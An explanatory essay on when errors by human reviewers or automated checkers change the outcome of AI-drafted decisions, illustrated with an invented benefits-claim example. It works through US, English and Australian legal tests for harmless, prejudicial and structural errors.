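# When errors in human or automated review change an AI system's final decision

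## What a review step does and how its errors can matter

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions usually check the system's output before a decision takes effect. A caseworker may read a drafted refusal before it is sent, or a second model may grade the first model's work. A claimant may also appeal, which leads an official to reopen the file. A review step is any human or automated stage that can approve, change, stop or reopen a proposed decision before it is final. Review steps also produce errors, some of which change what happens to the person concerned, though many do not. Anyone deciding whether to reverse a decision, compensate a claimant or redesign a process needs to know whether an error changed the outcome.

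Legislators place considerable trust in human review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 20 prohibit or restrict "solely" automated decisions, most notably the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Green objects that such policies assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms, when the vast majority of research suggests that they cannot do so reliably. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the results as mixed and cites tasks on which people working with a system decided more accurately when they could choose only among its proposed outputs. This disagreement is about reviewers in general and does not settle how a particular reviewer's mistake affected a particular case.

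### Stages and powers

A full decision pipeline has five stages: an AI system makes a proposal, an automated check screens it, a person reviews it, the organisation acts (for instance, by paying a claim or sending a letter), and the person affected may appeal. Many processes lack one or more of these stages, and one person can have several roles. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, ask their users for approval along the way, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that this makes users harder to distinguish from overseers. When a proposal becomes a decision can also be disputed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision.

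A review can prevent a harm only if it happens before the decision is acted on; after that, it can only help repair the harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, therefore concentrates on review during operation. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes this as the stage where oversight can be most consequential, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. The length of the delay matters less. Baum and Laux point out that if an organisation releases its decisions only after a batch review, the reviewer can still change each of them, whereas a weekly audit of the logs can only improve later decisions. An appeal falls between the two, since the decision has usually taken effect but is not yet final.

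Review steps also differ in what they can do to a proposal. The weakest power is to advise, which leaves the decision with someone else. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A step that routes cases determines who looks at each one and how closely. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes triage systems in public administration that determine the type or quality of human judgement a case receives. A veto stops a proposal without replacing it. Some reviewers can substitute their own decision, and an appeal body can reopen a closed case.

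Review steps also differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Baum and Laux describe a mandatory approval as a gate, because no decision issues without it. A veto window is a switch, because the decision goes out unless the reviewer vetoes it. If the reviewer falls asleep, a gate delays the decision, but a switch may let a wrong proposal take effect. Baum and Laux hold that a person who watches a switch and deliberately leaves it alone makes no causal difference to the output. This is correct if one compares her silence with having no reviewer. To judge an error, however, one has to compare it with what a proper review would have led to, and then silence about a wrong proposal can change the result.

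A reviewer's formal power to override a system may have little effect in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reviewer needs in order to intervene, including authority, skill, willingness and a feasible intervention. The EDPS adds that operators may not intervene because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Its example of heavy reliance is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

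### An example: 10,000 claims

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case in which an agency handles 10,000 benefit claims. An AI system drafts every decision, and 800 of the drafts are wrong. An automated checker flags 480 of the wrong drafts and 460 of the 9,200 correct ones. A human reviewer sees only the flagged drafts. She corrects 360 of the 480 wrong ones and wrongly changes 23 of the 460 correct ones. The agency issues all other drafts unchanged.

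| Draft | Checker | Human reviewer | Claims | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Flags it | Corrects it | 360 | Right |
| Wrong | Flags it | Approves it | 120 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Does not flag it | Does not see it | 320 | Wrong |
| Correct | Flags it | Approves it | 437 | Right |
| Correct | Flags it | Changes it | 23 | Wrong |
| Correct | Does not flag it | Does not see it | 8,740 | Right |

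The final count of wrong decisions is 320 + 120 + 23 = 463. Without any review it would have been 800, so the two steps together remove 360 errors and add 23.

The checker in this example can only route claims, but the 9,060 drafts it does not flag become decisions without anyone looking at them. The reviewer has the much stronger power to replace a decision, but she acts as a gate only for the 940 claims that reach her. The counts exclude appeals and assume that someone knows the right answer to every claim, which would not be true in a real agency.

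### How a review step goes wrong

A miss occurs when a review step lets a wrong proposal pass, and a false alarm occurs when it flags or reverses a correct one. The terms come from signal detection theory, the study of how an observer picks out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to the human oversight of AI. Gaube and colleagues give a similar account, in which a reviewer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in, so she can fail because a cue was unavailable to her or because she overlooked or misread it. In the claims example, the checker makes 320 misses and 460 false alarms, and the reviewer makes 120 misses and 23 false alarms.

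The two kinds of error seldom do equal harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) observes that a false alarm on a railway might only brake the train and cause a delay, whereas missing a person on the track would probably be much worse. Both errors can also occur in the same case. The checker might flag a wrong draft but mark the wrong field, missing the real fault and sending the reviewer to a correct entry. The railway paper cites a fault-detection experiment by Müller and colleagues in which this combination had a larger negative effect than the separate effects of a miss and a false alarm added together.

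Some misses begin with the automated aid. Kazim and Tomlinson borrow a distinction from aviation research between omission errors, where a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not raise it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. The agency's process builds in omission errors, since the reviewer never sees an unflagged draft. Her own 120 misses may be commission errors, but we can't tell from the counts. An official can also make a poor decision from accurate information, for instance by relying on a correct risk score and overlooking everything else in the file. But people don't necessarily defer to machines. Kazim and Tomlinson report three Dutch experiments, with 2,854 participants in all, in which people were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a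 person.

A skipped review differs from a miss because the reviewer clicks "approve" without opening the file. If the draft happens to be correct, the right decision still goes out, so the skipped review can easily go unnoticed in counts of right and wrong results. Baum and Laux observe that such a rubber stamp satisfies the formal requirement of a person in the process but provides no meaningful oversight.

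The figures in the table also don't show when a reviewer reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose the reviewer overturns a refusal because she has confused two claimants' files, and the refusal happens to be wrong on other grounds. The claim is counted among the 360 corrections, although the same confusion would turn a correct draft into a wrong decision.

Finally, a step may raise a correct flag, but the handover fails and nobody acts on it. The alert may go to a queue that no one reads, or to a person who lacks the authority to stop the process. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their documentation template to a hiring process. The process had two formally designated overseers, and responsibility could fall between them.

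### What can become of an error

Many review errors don't change the final decision. For example, the reviewer may skip a draft that was correct anyway, or the checker may overlook a misspelt street name that doesn't affect entitlement. Later stages correct other errors. The checker wrongly flagged 437 correct drafts that the reviewer then approved. These false alarms took up her time, but affected the claimants only by causing some delay. Appeals could also correct some of the 463 wrong decisions, but only if the claimants file them.

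An error decides the result alone when correcting only that error would have changed the decision. Each of the reviewer's 120 misses did so. She had the wrong draft in front of her and could have replaced it, and there was no further check before the letter went to the claimant. An error can decide the result alone even when something else also went wrong, as it did here, because each draft was already wrong when she reviewed it.

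The checker's 320 misses are harder to classify. A flag would only have sent the draft to a reviewer, who lets some wrong drafts stand. If she would have corrected the draft, the missing flag changed the final decision. But for drafts she would have approved anyway, the wrong decision resulted from the miss together with her own weakness as a reviewer, and the agency would have had to fix both to get the claim right. We cannot tell from the table how many of the 320 belong to each group.

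### Three questions and the but-for test

Three questions about a reviewed decision are easy to confuse: whether the review was flawed, whether the final decision was wrong, and whether the flaw changed the decision. Answering one does not settle the others.

- The draft correctly grants a claim. The checker flags it, and the reviewer looks at it and approves it. The review was flawed, because the checker raised a false alarm, but the decision is right and the flaw did not change it.
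- The draft refuses a claim because an employer reported the wrong salary. The reviewer examines everything the rules require, finds nothing amiss and approves. The decision is wrong and the review step has let it pass, which makes this a miss, but no one carried out the review badly.
- The draft contains the same false salary, and this time the reviewer approves it without opening the file. The review was flawed and the decision is wrong. The flaw still changed nothing, because the file would not have revealed the mistake.
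- The reviewer again approves without opening the file, but the file contains a payslip that contradicts the draft and that she would have noticed and acted on. Here the answer to all three questions is yes.

Less obviously, a review error can change a wrong decision into a right one, as it did when the reviewer confused two files.

The third question requires a counterfactual comparison. Under the but-for test, an error caused the result if the result would have been different without it. In the employment discrimination case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, Gorsuch (2020) wrote for the US Supreme Court that the test directs a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". For a review step, this means replacing the flawed step with a proper one, keeping the claim, the draft and the other stages the same, and asking what the final decision would have been.

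In English medical cases, compensation can depend on whether an error changed the outcome. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, a hospital failed to give an antidote to a man with arsenic poisoning. His widow received no compensation because the judge concluded that the antidote could not have reached him in time. The Law Gazette discusses this case alongside *Robinson v Post Office*, in which a doctor gave a full dose of anti-tetanus serum without first giving the required test dose. Omitting the test did not attract compensation for the injury because the test would have revealed nothing in the time available. The example of the unopened file with the false salary is similar.

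Sometimes both sides accept that an error occurred and dispute only its effect. In a Court of Appeal judgment published by The National Archives, a general practitioner admitted that he had breached his duty by failing to refer Doreen Marshall to hospital the day before she died of a pulmonary embolism, but denied that this had caused her death. The parties had agreed on the damages he would owe if it had, so the remaining question was whether she would have survived with a prompt referral. The trial judge found for her husband, and the doctor appealed.

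Applying the test requires specifying exactly which error to remove. If the reviewer wrongly approved a draft, removing that error means she corrects it, and the result changes. Removing a skipped review means only that she reads the file. She might still approve the draft, as she did with 120 of the 480 wrong drafts that reached her.

Gorsuch acknowledges that the standard can be sweeping, because events often have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, each may be a but-for cause of the collision. The 23 correct drafts that the reviewer spoiled also had two but-for causes. She saw them only because the checker flagged them, and the flags would have done no harm if she had approved the drafts. The agency therefore cannot excuse either step by blaming the other. The test needs more care when either of two errors would have been enough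 by itself, because removing one then changes nothing. It also leaves open how probable the different result must be, and courts have not settled on a single answer.

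## Legal tests of how likely a different result must be

Courts rarely know for certain what would have happened without an error, so they need one rule for how likely a different result must be and another for which side has to prove it. These rules vary between countries and, in the United States, between kinds of case. Most come from criminal appeals or court challenges to government decisions, so they do not bind an agency that is only checking its own reviewers, but an agency whose decisions end up in court will have to satisfy one of them.

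### Why courts excuse errors

American appeal courts in the nineteenth century sometimes reversed convictions over slips that could hardly have misled anyone. The Supreme Court of California once overturned a conviction because the indictment spelt "larceny" as "larcey". Under a harmless error rule, a court can acknowledge such a mistake and still leave the decision in place.

Wetmore (2026), in *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity*, describes the usual, practical defence of the rule, which is that it keeps judgments final and avoids needless retrials. Justice O'Connor gave another justification in *Strickland v. Washington*, based on the purpose of the right in question. In a passage published by the legal research service Alexi, she reasoned that the right to a lawyer exists so that people can rely on the outcome of a trial, and that a lawyer's mistake does not defeat that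 purpose if it had no effect on the judgment.

O'Connor's reasoning works less well for rules that serve some other purpose, such as treating people with respect or keeping officials within their powers. US courts also overturn decisions for a small group of structural errors, whatever their effect on the result.

### The main tests

In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the prosecutor had repeatedly commented to the jury on the defendants' failure to testify, and the judge had also instructed the jury on it. The US Supreme Court held that a court may excuse a constitutional error only if it can declare the error "harmless beyond a reasonable doubt". The Court reversed the convictions because the State had not shown that the comments and the instruction did not contribute to them. In *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited*, Greabe (2016) points out that the Court put the burden of proving harmlessness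 on the government but never explained the legal status of this obligation. Commentators still disagree about whether the Constitution requires it.

Errors that do not breach the Constitution come under an older test that is easier for the government to satisfy. The Supreme Court set it out in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), where prosecutors had charged the defendants with a single conspiracy to obtain housing loans by fraud, although the evidence showed several. Under this test, a conviction stands only if the judge can say "with fair assurance" that the error did not substantially sway the judgment, according to an excerpt from Alexi. A judge who remains in "grave doubt" must set the conviction aside. In a 1979 judgment also excerpted by Alexi, the Second Circuit, a federal appeal court, called *Kotteakos* the "lodestar" for such errors in federal criminal cases.

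Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defendant who challenges a result because of his lawyer's mistakes must show a "reasonable probability" that it would have been different without them. The Supreme Court defined this as "a probability sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". PastPaperHero's summary for law students, *Strickland v. Washington, 466 U.S. 668 (1984)*, notes that the defendant need not show that a different result was more likely than not. The Court still upheld Washington's death sentence.

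For federal agencies, section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires only that courts take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error". The leading case on this rule is the Supreme Court's *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009). The Department of Veterans Affairs had sent two claimants deficient notices about their claims. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeal court, presumed that any such error was prejudicial and required the department to prove otherwise. The Supreme Court found this approach "too complex and rigid" (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Shinseki v. Sanders*). Under the rule that replaced it, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Shinseki v. Sanders* summarises it, a court never assumes prejudice, and the party challenging the decision has to prove it. The Court did not say how probable a different result must be.

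In England, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if a substantially different outcome was highly unlikely. Parliament added this test through a provision headed *Likelihood of substantially different outcome for applicant*. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* explain that the court must also refuse permission to bring such a claim. There is an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. The section does not assign a burden of proof, but doubt helps the claimant because the duty to refuse arises only once the court is confident enough.

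Two English cases show that relief can depend on a judge's prediction of what would have happened without the error. The Court of Appeal judgment in *Sophie Coulthard & Anor, R (on the application of)* records that Lang J found a breach of the public sector equality duty in the orders restricting XL Bully dogs, but held that she had to refuse relief because compliance was highly unlikely to have made a substantial difference. In *Hippolyte*, a woman sought indefinite leave to remain in the UK. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026), Sheldon J found that the Home Secretary had failed to consider using her discretion in favour of an applicant who did not meet the criteria, but he also refused relief. The Court of Appeal reversed him. Jackson, in *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, describes this as the first time an appeal court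 had overturned a refusal on this ground.

Australian courts require much less of a claimant. AUSPUBLAW's *What If?* explains the test from *LPDT* (2024), a case about a tribunal's refusal to restore the visa of a man sentenced to imprisonment. An error is material if there is a "realistic possibility" that the decision could have been different without it, and the claimant must establish this. The judges of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, had disagreed about materiality for years, but the court says in its summary of the unanimous judgment that they put those differences aside.

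CommBar Matters' *An "Undemanding" Standard* reports that under an earlier Australian case, *Nathanson* (2022), a claimant must prove the historical facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning they are more likely true than not. The court then uses "reasonable conjecture" from those facts to decide whether the result might have changed. Mr Nathanson did not have to produce the evidence or arguments he would have put forward if the tribunal had treated him fairly.

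| Test | Wording | Who must prove what | How large a chance of a different result is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chapman* (US, constitutional errors in criminal trials) | "harmless beyond a reasonable doubt" | The government must prove that the error was harmless | Enough to leave a reasonable doubt |
| *Kotteakos* (US, other errors in federal criminal trials) | "fair assurance"; "grave doubt" | The judge must be assured that the error did not substantially sway the verdict; grave doubt favours the defendant | Not stated as a chance, since the test concerns the error's influence |
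| *Strickland* (US, mistakes by defence lawyers) | "reasonable probability" | The defendant must prove prejudice | Enough to undermine confidence; may be below one half |
| Section 706 and *Sanders* (US, federal agencies) | "the rule of prejudicial error" | The party attacking the decision must prove prejudice | Unsettled |
| Section 31(2A) (England) | "highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different" | The statute does not say; the court must be satisfied before it refuses relief | More than the small chance that "highly likely" leaves open |
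| *LPDT* (Australia) | "realistic possibility" | The claimant must prove the facts and the possibility | A real one, even if well below one half |

### Influence on the decision and the same result without the error

Courts applying these tests may be asking whether the error influenced the actual decision, or whether a correct process would have reached the same decision. Suppose a reviewer refuses a claim mainly because she wrongly believes that the claimant missed an interview, but the file also shows that the claimant's savings are over the limit. The mistaken belief influenced the refusal, but a careful reviewer would have refused the claim too.

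In *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), the US Supreme Court made the error's influence on the verdict the test for constitutional errors in criminal trials. To uphold a conviction, a court must be sure that this jury's verdict was not attributable to the error. It is not enough that another jury would surely have convicted in a trial without the error. Under *Kotteakos*, too, a judge may not simply remove the part of the trial that the error affected and check whether enough evidence remains to support the result.

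The tests in *Strickland*, section 31(2A) and *LPDT* instead compare the actual result with the one that would have followed without the error. They are all versions of the but-for test, but they require different degrees of certainty. The but-for test is usually harder for the person complaining. If removing an error would have changed the result, the error must have influenced the decision, but an error can also influence a decision that would have gone the same way without it, as in the missed interview example.

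The evidence a court needs also depends on which question it asks. To find out whether an error influenced a reviewer, a court would look at her notes, the reasons she gave and perhaps how long she had the file open. If the court asks instead whether a proper review would have reached the same result, it needs to know how competent reviewers decide similar files. An agency that keeps only its final decisions can't answer either question well.

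US courts reviewing federal agencies use versions of both outcome-based and record-based tests. Under an outcome-based test, the court asks whether the agency would have made the same decision without the error. Under a record-based test, it asks whether the error affected the findings and evidence the agency relied on. If an agency gave ten independent reasons for a refusal and one was false, a court can see from the record that the other nine were unaffected. But the record may not show whether the agency would still have used its discretion to refuse for those nine reasons alone. A court that assumes it would have is predicting the outcome.

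A court may refuse to treat an error as harmless even when an observer is confident that the result would be the same without it. In *U.S. v. Romero*, the Ninth Circuit declined to treat a legal error as harmless in the sentencing of a defendant who had tried to smuggle more than 25 pounds of methamphetamine into the country. A legal blogger agreed with the dissenting judge that the error was harmless as a practical matter, and had almost no doubt that the trial judge would impose the same sentence again (*U.S. v. Romero*, 2026).

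A flaw in one part of a decision may also affect another. In a 2025 judgment published by the Federal Court of Australia, the appellant argued that unfair treatment on one issue could realistically have changed the decision on another. The court held that the error was material. So a mistake about the claimant's address could matter in a reviewed claim if it also made the reviewer doubt his honesty.

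### When a court may not decide for the agency

A court that predicts what an agency would have done comes close to making the decision itself. In US administrative law, this conflicts with the rule from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave. If Congress has entrusted a judgement to an agency, the court may not supply a better reason for it. The court normally sends the case back (a remand) for a new decision or a better explanation.

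The Supreme Court's *Harry C. Calcutt, III v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023) applied this rule strictly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, had found that the former head of a Michigan bank mismanaged one of the bank's loan relationships. The agency removed him from office, barred him from banking and imposed $125,000 in penalties. The Sixth Circuit appeals court concluded that the FDIC had made two legal errors but upheld the sanctions.

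The Supreme Court reversed this ruling because the Sixth Circuit had relied on a different legal rationale from the FDIC's, and it ordered the case sent back to the FDIC for reconsideration. Willamette Law Online's *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023) quotes the Court's statement that a remand is the proper course "except in rare circumstances". The Court acknowledged that a remand may be unwarranted if the law required the agency to act as it did. In that situation, the agency has no choice that a court could take away.

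Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, criticised the *Calcutt* decision in a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. He wrote that every federal appeal court upholds flawed agency decisions when it is confident that the agency would decide the same way again, because a remand would be a waste. He argued that the APA supports this practice and that the opinion did not mention the relevant provision. Bagley has a point about the missing provision, but the practice depends on how confident a court may properly be about what an agency would decide.

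The conflict reached the Supreme Court in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told e-cigarette makers that their marketing plans would be "critical" to their applications. It then refused applications for flavoured products without considering the plans. The Fifth Circuit held that this change of position was unlawful. The FDA did not contest that finding before the Supreme Court, but argued that the error was harmless because it had later reviewed materially indistinguishable plans from other manufacturers and refused their applications as well.

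The full Fifth Circuit had rejected this argument in 2024. The majority objected that the agency was asking the court to excuse its error because it promised to refuse the applications again. The majority read *Calcutt* as allowing a court to excuse an agency's error only if the law would have required the same action anyway.

The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Circuit had read *Calcutt* too broadly. It said a remand is also pointless when the error clearly "had no bearing on the procedure used or the substance of [the] decision reached", quoting an earlier case, *Massachusetts Trustees*. The Court gave the example of a decision that rests on many factual findings, only one of which is unsound. It added that there may be other exceptions.

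But the Court did not accept the FDA's position either. If a court could uphold any flawed decision that the agency would have repeated, the harmless error rule might effectively eliminate the remand rule. The Court quoted an article by Judge Henry Friendly, who wrote that a court should generally send the case back even when there is a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by different reasoning. The FDA also identified no earlier case in which the Supreme Court had treated a later agency decision as proof that a legal error was harmless.

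The Court reconciled the two rules only in part. It reasoned that to take "due account" of the harmless error rule, courts should adapt it to administrative law, including the remand rule, rather than apply it to agencies exactly as in an ordinary civil case. By the time of the hearing, the FDA was no longer asking the Court to decide whether its error was harmless, so the Court returned that question to the Fifth Circuit. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) says the Court gave little additional guidance.

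It is unclear whether the Fifth Circuit has since ruled on the unread marketing plans. Its later e-cigarette decisions concern other applicants. In *VDX Distro v. FDA* (2026), as FDA Law Blog reports, it rejected a complaint about how the FDA had applied its public health standard to a company's marketing plan. According to *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the FDA had looked at that company's proposed marketing restrictions and found them inadequate. This is consistent with the FDA's claim that reading the earlier plans would have made no difference, although by then the agency had a reason to defend that claim. The Fifth Circuit still set aside the FDA's refusal in *NicQuid*, because the agency had adopted the standard behind it without first inviting public comment.

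The same court also found that any failure by the FDA to use notice-and-comment procedures was harmless when the agency removed two diabetes and weight-loss drugs from its list of shortages. It upheld the removals in rulings reported in Mealey's *5th Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment For FDA In GLP-1 Drug Shortage Delisting* (2026). The type of procedural error alone does not show whether a court will excuse it.

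The claims agency would face a similar difficulty if a US court applied these rules to it. If its reviewer never opened a file, the agency could argue that a careful reviewer would have refused the claim on the evidence in it. That argument should succeed if the rules on claims required a refusal, but if the reviewer had to weigh several considerations, the court would be doing her job by accepting it.

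### A 30% chance of a different decision

Suppose that the reviewer approved a drafted refusal without opening the file, that the medical evidence was borderline, and that there is a 30% chance a sound review would have led to the claim being granted. The 30% counts only differences due to the missing review, not ordinary variation between reviewers. Estimating such a figure is a separate problem. No court would apply all of these tests to one benefit claim, but using the same number for each shows how much they differ. Courts do not state numerical thresholds, so the percentages here are only illustrative.

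The claimant would clearly succeed under *Chapman*. The agency would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the flawed review did not contribute to the refusal, and it could not do so when there was a 30% chance that the review changed the result. She should also succeed under *LPDT*, since a 30% chance is a realistic possibility. She would still have to prove the underlying facts, such as the reviewer's failure to open the file.

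She would probably succeed under *Kotteakos*, because a judge who is 70% confident of the same result could hardly say with "fair assurance" that the flaw did not matter. But the phrase has no fixed meaning, and the 30% chance of a different result does not directly measure how much the flaw influenced the decision. A judge who examined how the agency made the decision might conclude otherwise.

Section 31(2A) probably wouldn't prevent the court from granting relief. There is a 70% chance that the outcome would have been the same, which falls short if "highly likely" means something like 80% or more. A judge who reads "highly likely" less strictly might have to refuse relief. The word "substantially" could matter too. If a proper review would only have moved the start of the benefit by a day, the outcome might not count as substantially different.

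The answer is much less certain under *Strickland*. The claimant doesn't need to show a 50% chance of a different result, so a 30% chance does not defeat her case, but judges could disagree about whether it undermines confidence in the refusal.

The outcome under *Sanders* is also uncertain, because she must prove prejudice and the decision does not define exactly what counts. If she has to show that a different result was more likely than not, she loses, because there was a 70% chance of the same result. She has a better case if prejudice can mean that nobody considered her evidence. A court that follows Judge Friendly's version of the remand rule would also be likely to send her claim back. He thought a strong possibility of the same result was not enough to refuse a remand, and a 70% chance is at most a strong possibility.

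The tests' results differ less at other probabilities. If the chance of a different decision were 60%, the claimant should succeed under all of them. At 2%, she would almost certainly fail under section 31(2A), *Strickland* and *Sanders*, at least if the court compares only the outcomes. The result under *Chapman* and *LPDT* would be arguable, because a judge could treat so small a chance as either a reasonable doubt or a merely theoretical one.

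The burden of proof matters most when nobody can estimate the chance of a different result. If the agency has lost the file, for example, the loss would count against the agency under *Chapman*, because it could not show that the error was harmless. Under *Sanders* the claimant would bear the consequences of the agency's loss. The Australian approach is less harsh on her than *Sanders*, because the court can rely on reasonable conjecture once she has proved the basic facts. Requiring the agency to prove harmlessness also gives it a reason to keep better records of its reviews.

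### The criticism that judges substitute their own view

The tests are meant to measure the effect of an error, but Wetmore argues that judges in US criminal cases have gradually moved to assessing for themselves whether the defendant is guilty. A judge who is convinced of the defendant's guilt can easily conclude that the error made no difference, even though the jury, which was supposed to decide guilt, may have relied on the evidence it should not have heard.

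This began soon after *Chapman*. In *Harrington v. California* (1969), the jury at a joint murder trial heard confessions by Harrington's co-defendants. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because it considered the other evidence against him overwhelming. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the Court had asked how strong the remaining evidence was instead of whether the error had contributed to the verdict.

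Such a shift is harder to detect because the tests are vague. Epps, in *The Right Approach to Harmless Error*, argues that the traditional view of harmless constitutional error gives no useful guidance on how to conduct the review. In England, Wallace sets out a related objection to section 31(2A), that judges are ill-equipped to predict what a decision-maker would have done. A judge sees the papers from one case and may not know how often officials depart from a draft.

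Edwards proposes that courts empirically test claims about the harm done by trial errors. On a direct appeal, the prosecution would have to prove that an error was harmless, and in later proceedings, the defendant would have to prove that it was harmful. Judges would then have evidence to rely on besides their own impression of the case. Even with good evidence about an error's effect, a court would still have to decide how large a risk of a wrong result is acceptable.

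Defenders of the harmless error rule can answer that some drift is worth accepting because a retrial takes time and money, witnesses may have died or forgotten what they saw, and the result may well be the same. Bagley, writing on Notice & Comment, argues for a relatively forgiving approach to agencies too. Excusing more of their errors might not change their incentives much, because an agency cannot count on a court to excuse its next mistake and will still fear judicial review.

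The argument from cost depends on what has to be repeated. Suppose a benefits agency has 100 refusals, each with the same 30% chance of a different decision. A rule that required more than a 50% chance would leave all of them in place, including about 30 that a sound review would have changed. Reopening all 100 would take about three reviews for each changed decision. If the chance were 2%, it would take about 50 reviews for each. A retrial for every such case would be very expensive, but the agency may need only another hour with the file.

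## Errors that undo a decision whatever the result

The legal tests for prejudice all depend in some way on how an error affected the decision. US courts treat structural errors differently. If a defendant objects to one at trial and raises it again on direct appeal, the court will generally order a new trial without asking whether the verdict would have been the same. Some data protection laws work similarly. They require a person to take a real part in certain decisions, and an organisation can break them even when its decision is correct.

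### Why some errors are structural

When the US Supreme Court created the *Chapman* test, it recognised that courts should not excuse some errors as harmless. In a later case, quoted in *Weaver v. Massachusetts*, the Court described a structural error as one that affects "the framework within which the trial proceeds".

The Court explained the reasons for this category in *Weaver* (2017). At Kentel Weaver's trial for a fatal shooting in Boston, potential jurors filled the courtroom, and for two days a court officer turned everyone else away, including Weaver's mother. This breached his right to a public trial, an error that US courts treat as structural. His lawyer wrongly believed the closure was lawful and did not object.

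The opinion, published by FindLaw, gives at least three reasons for treating an error as structural. First, some rights protect something other than the accuracy of the verdict. A defendant who represents himself is usually more likely to be convicted, so if a court refuses to let him, it makes little sense to ask whether he would have done better. Second, some errors have effects that are too hard to measure. If a court denies a defendant the lawyer he chose, nobody can work out how that lawyer would have run the trial. Third, some errors always make a trial fundamentally unfair, such as denying a lawyer to a defendant who can't afford one. More than one reason may apply to the same error.

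These rules were made for criminal trials, but the reasons for them also make sense for a benefits agency. If the agency promises claimants that they can speak to the reviewer before she refuses a claim, breaking that promise wrongs even a claimant whose case was hopeless, because the promise is partly a matter of respect. If the agency gives a discretionary claim to an official who has no power to decide it, we may never know what an authorised official would have done. If the agency pays a reviewer a bonus for each refusal, all her reviews are unfair, including those where the refusal was right.

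Weaver still lost. He first complained about the closure five years after his conviction, when he argued that his lawyer should have objected. The Court held that a defendant who raises the error this way must show either a reasonable probability of a different outcome or that the error made his trial fundamentally unfair. Weaver could show neither, because the evidence against him, which included a confession, was strong, and the jury heard it in an open courtroom.

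The Court gave practical reasons for treating late complaints differently. If the lawyer had objected at the time, the judge could have opened the courtroom or explained why it had to stay closed. A retrial many years later is more costly and less reliable. But a defendant who complains late has to prove the error's effect, and courts treat public-trial errors as structural partly because that effect is so hard to assess. Justices Breyer and Kagan dissented.

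In *Weaver*, the Court said that calling an error "structural" means only that the government cannot save the conviction by proving the error harmless. SCOTUSblog notes that the ruling covers only the narrow situation in that case, and that the right remedy varies from one structural error to another.

### A compromised member of a panel

Terrance Williams murdered a man in Philadelphia in 1984, soon after turning 18. The trial prosecutor wrote a memorandum asking her superiors for permission to seek the death penalty, and the district attorney, Ronald Castille, wrote his approval at the bottom. The jury sentenced Williams to death. Almost three decades later, a Pennsylvania court found that the prosecutor had suppressed evidence that could have helped Williams, and it set aside his death sentence.

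The state took the case to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was now chief justice. Williams asked him to withdraw. Castille refused without giving a reason and voted with his colleagues to reinstate the sentence. All six justices supported that result, so without Castille the vote would still have been five to none.

In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016; opinion on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a judge must not hear a case in which he earlier had a significant, personal part in a critical decision as a prosecutor. If he does, the error is structural whether or not his vote decided the case. A simple but-for test based on the votes would have treated the judge's participation in *Williams* as harmless.

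The Court rejected a harmless error test mainly because judges on a panel try to persuade one another. Castille's vote may have been unnecessary only because he had already convinced the others. SCOTUSblog's analysis of the case explains that the confidentiality of these discussions was also important to the Court's decision. An inquiry into Castille's influence would have required his colleagues to reveal what they had said in private. The Court added that one biased member damages the reputation of the whole court.

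Pennsylvania objected that a rehearing might not fix the problem, because the remaining justices had already heard Castille's views. The Court accepted that it could not guarantee complete relief, but did not think this justified denying Williams a remedy altogether. Without Castille, the other justices could discuss arguments they might have avoided the first time.

The encyclopedia article *Williams v. Pennsylvania* cites a report that a divided Pennsylvania court later upheld the order for a new sentencing hearing, and says that Williams received life imprisonment without parole. The change from the original six votes for death doesn't prove that Castille had swayed his colleagues, because new justices held several of the court's seats by then.

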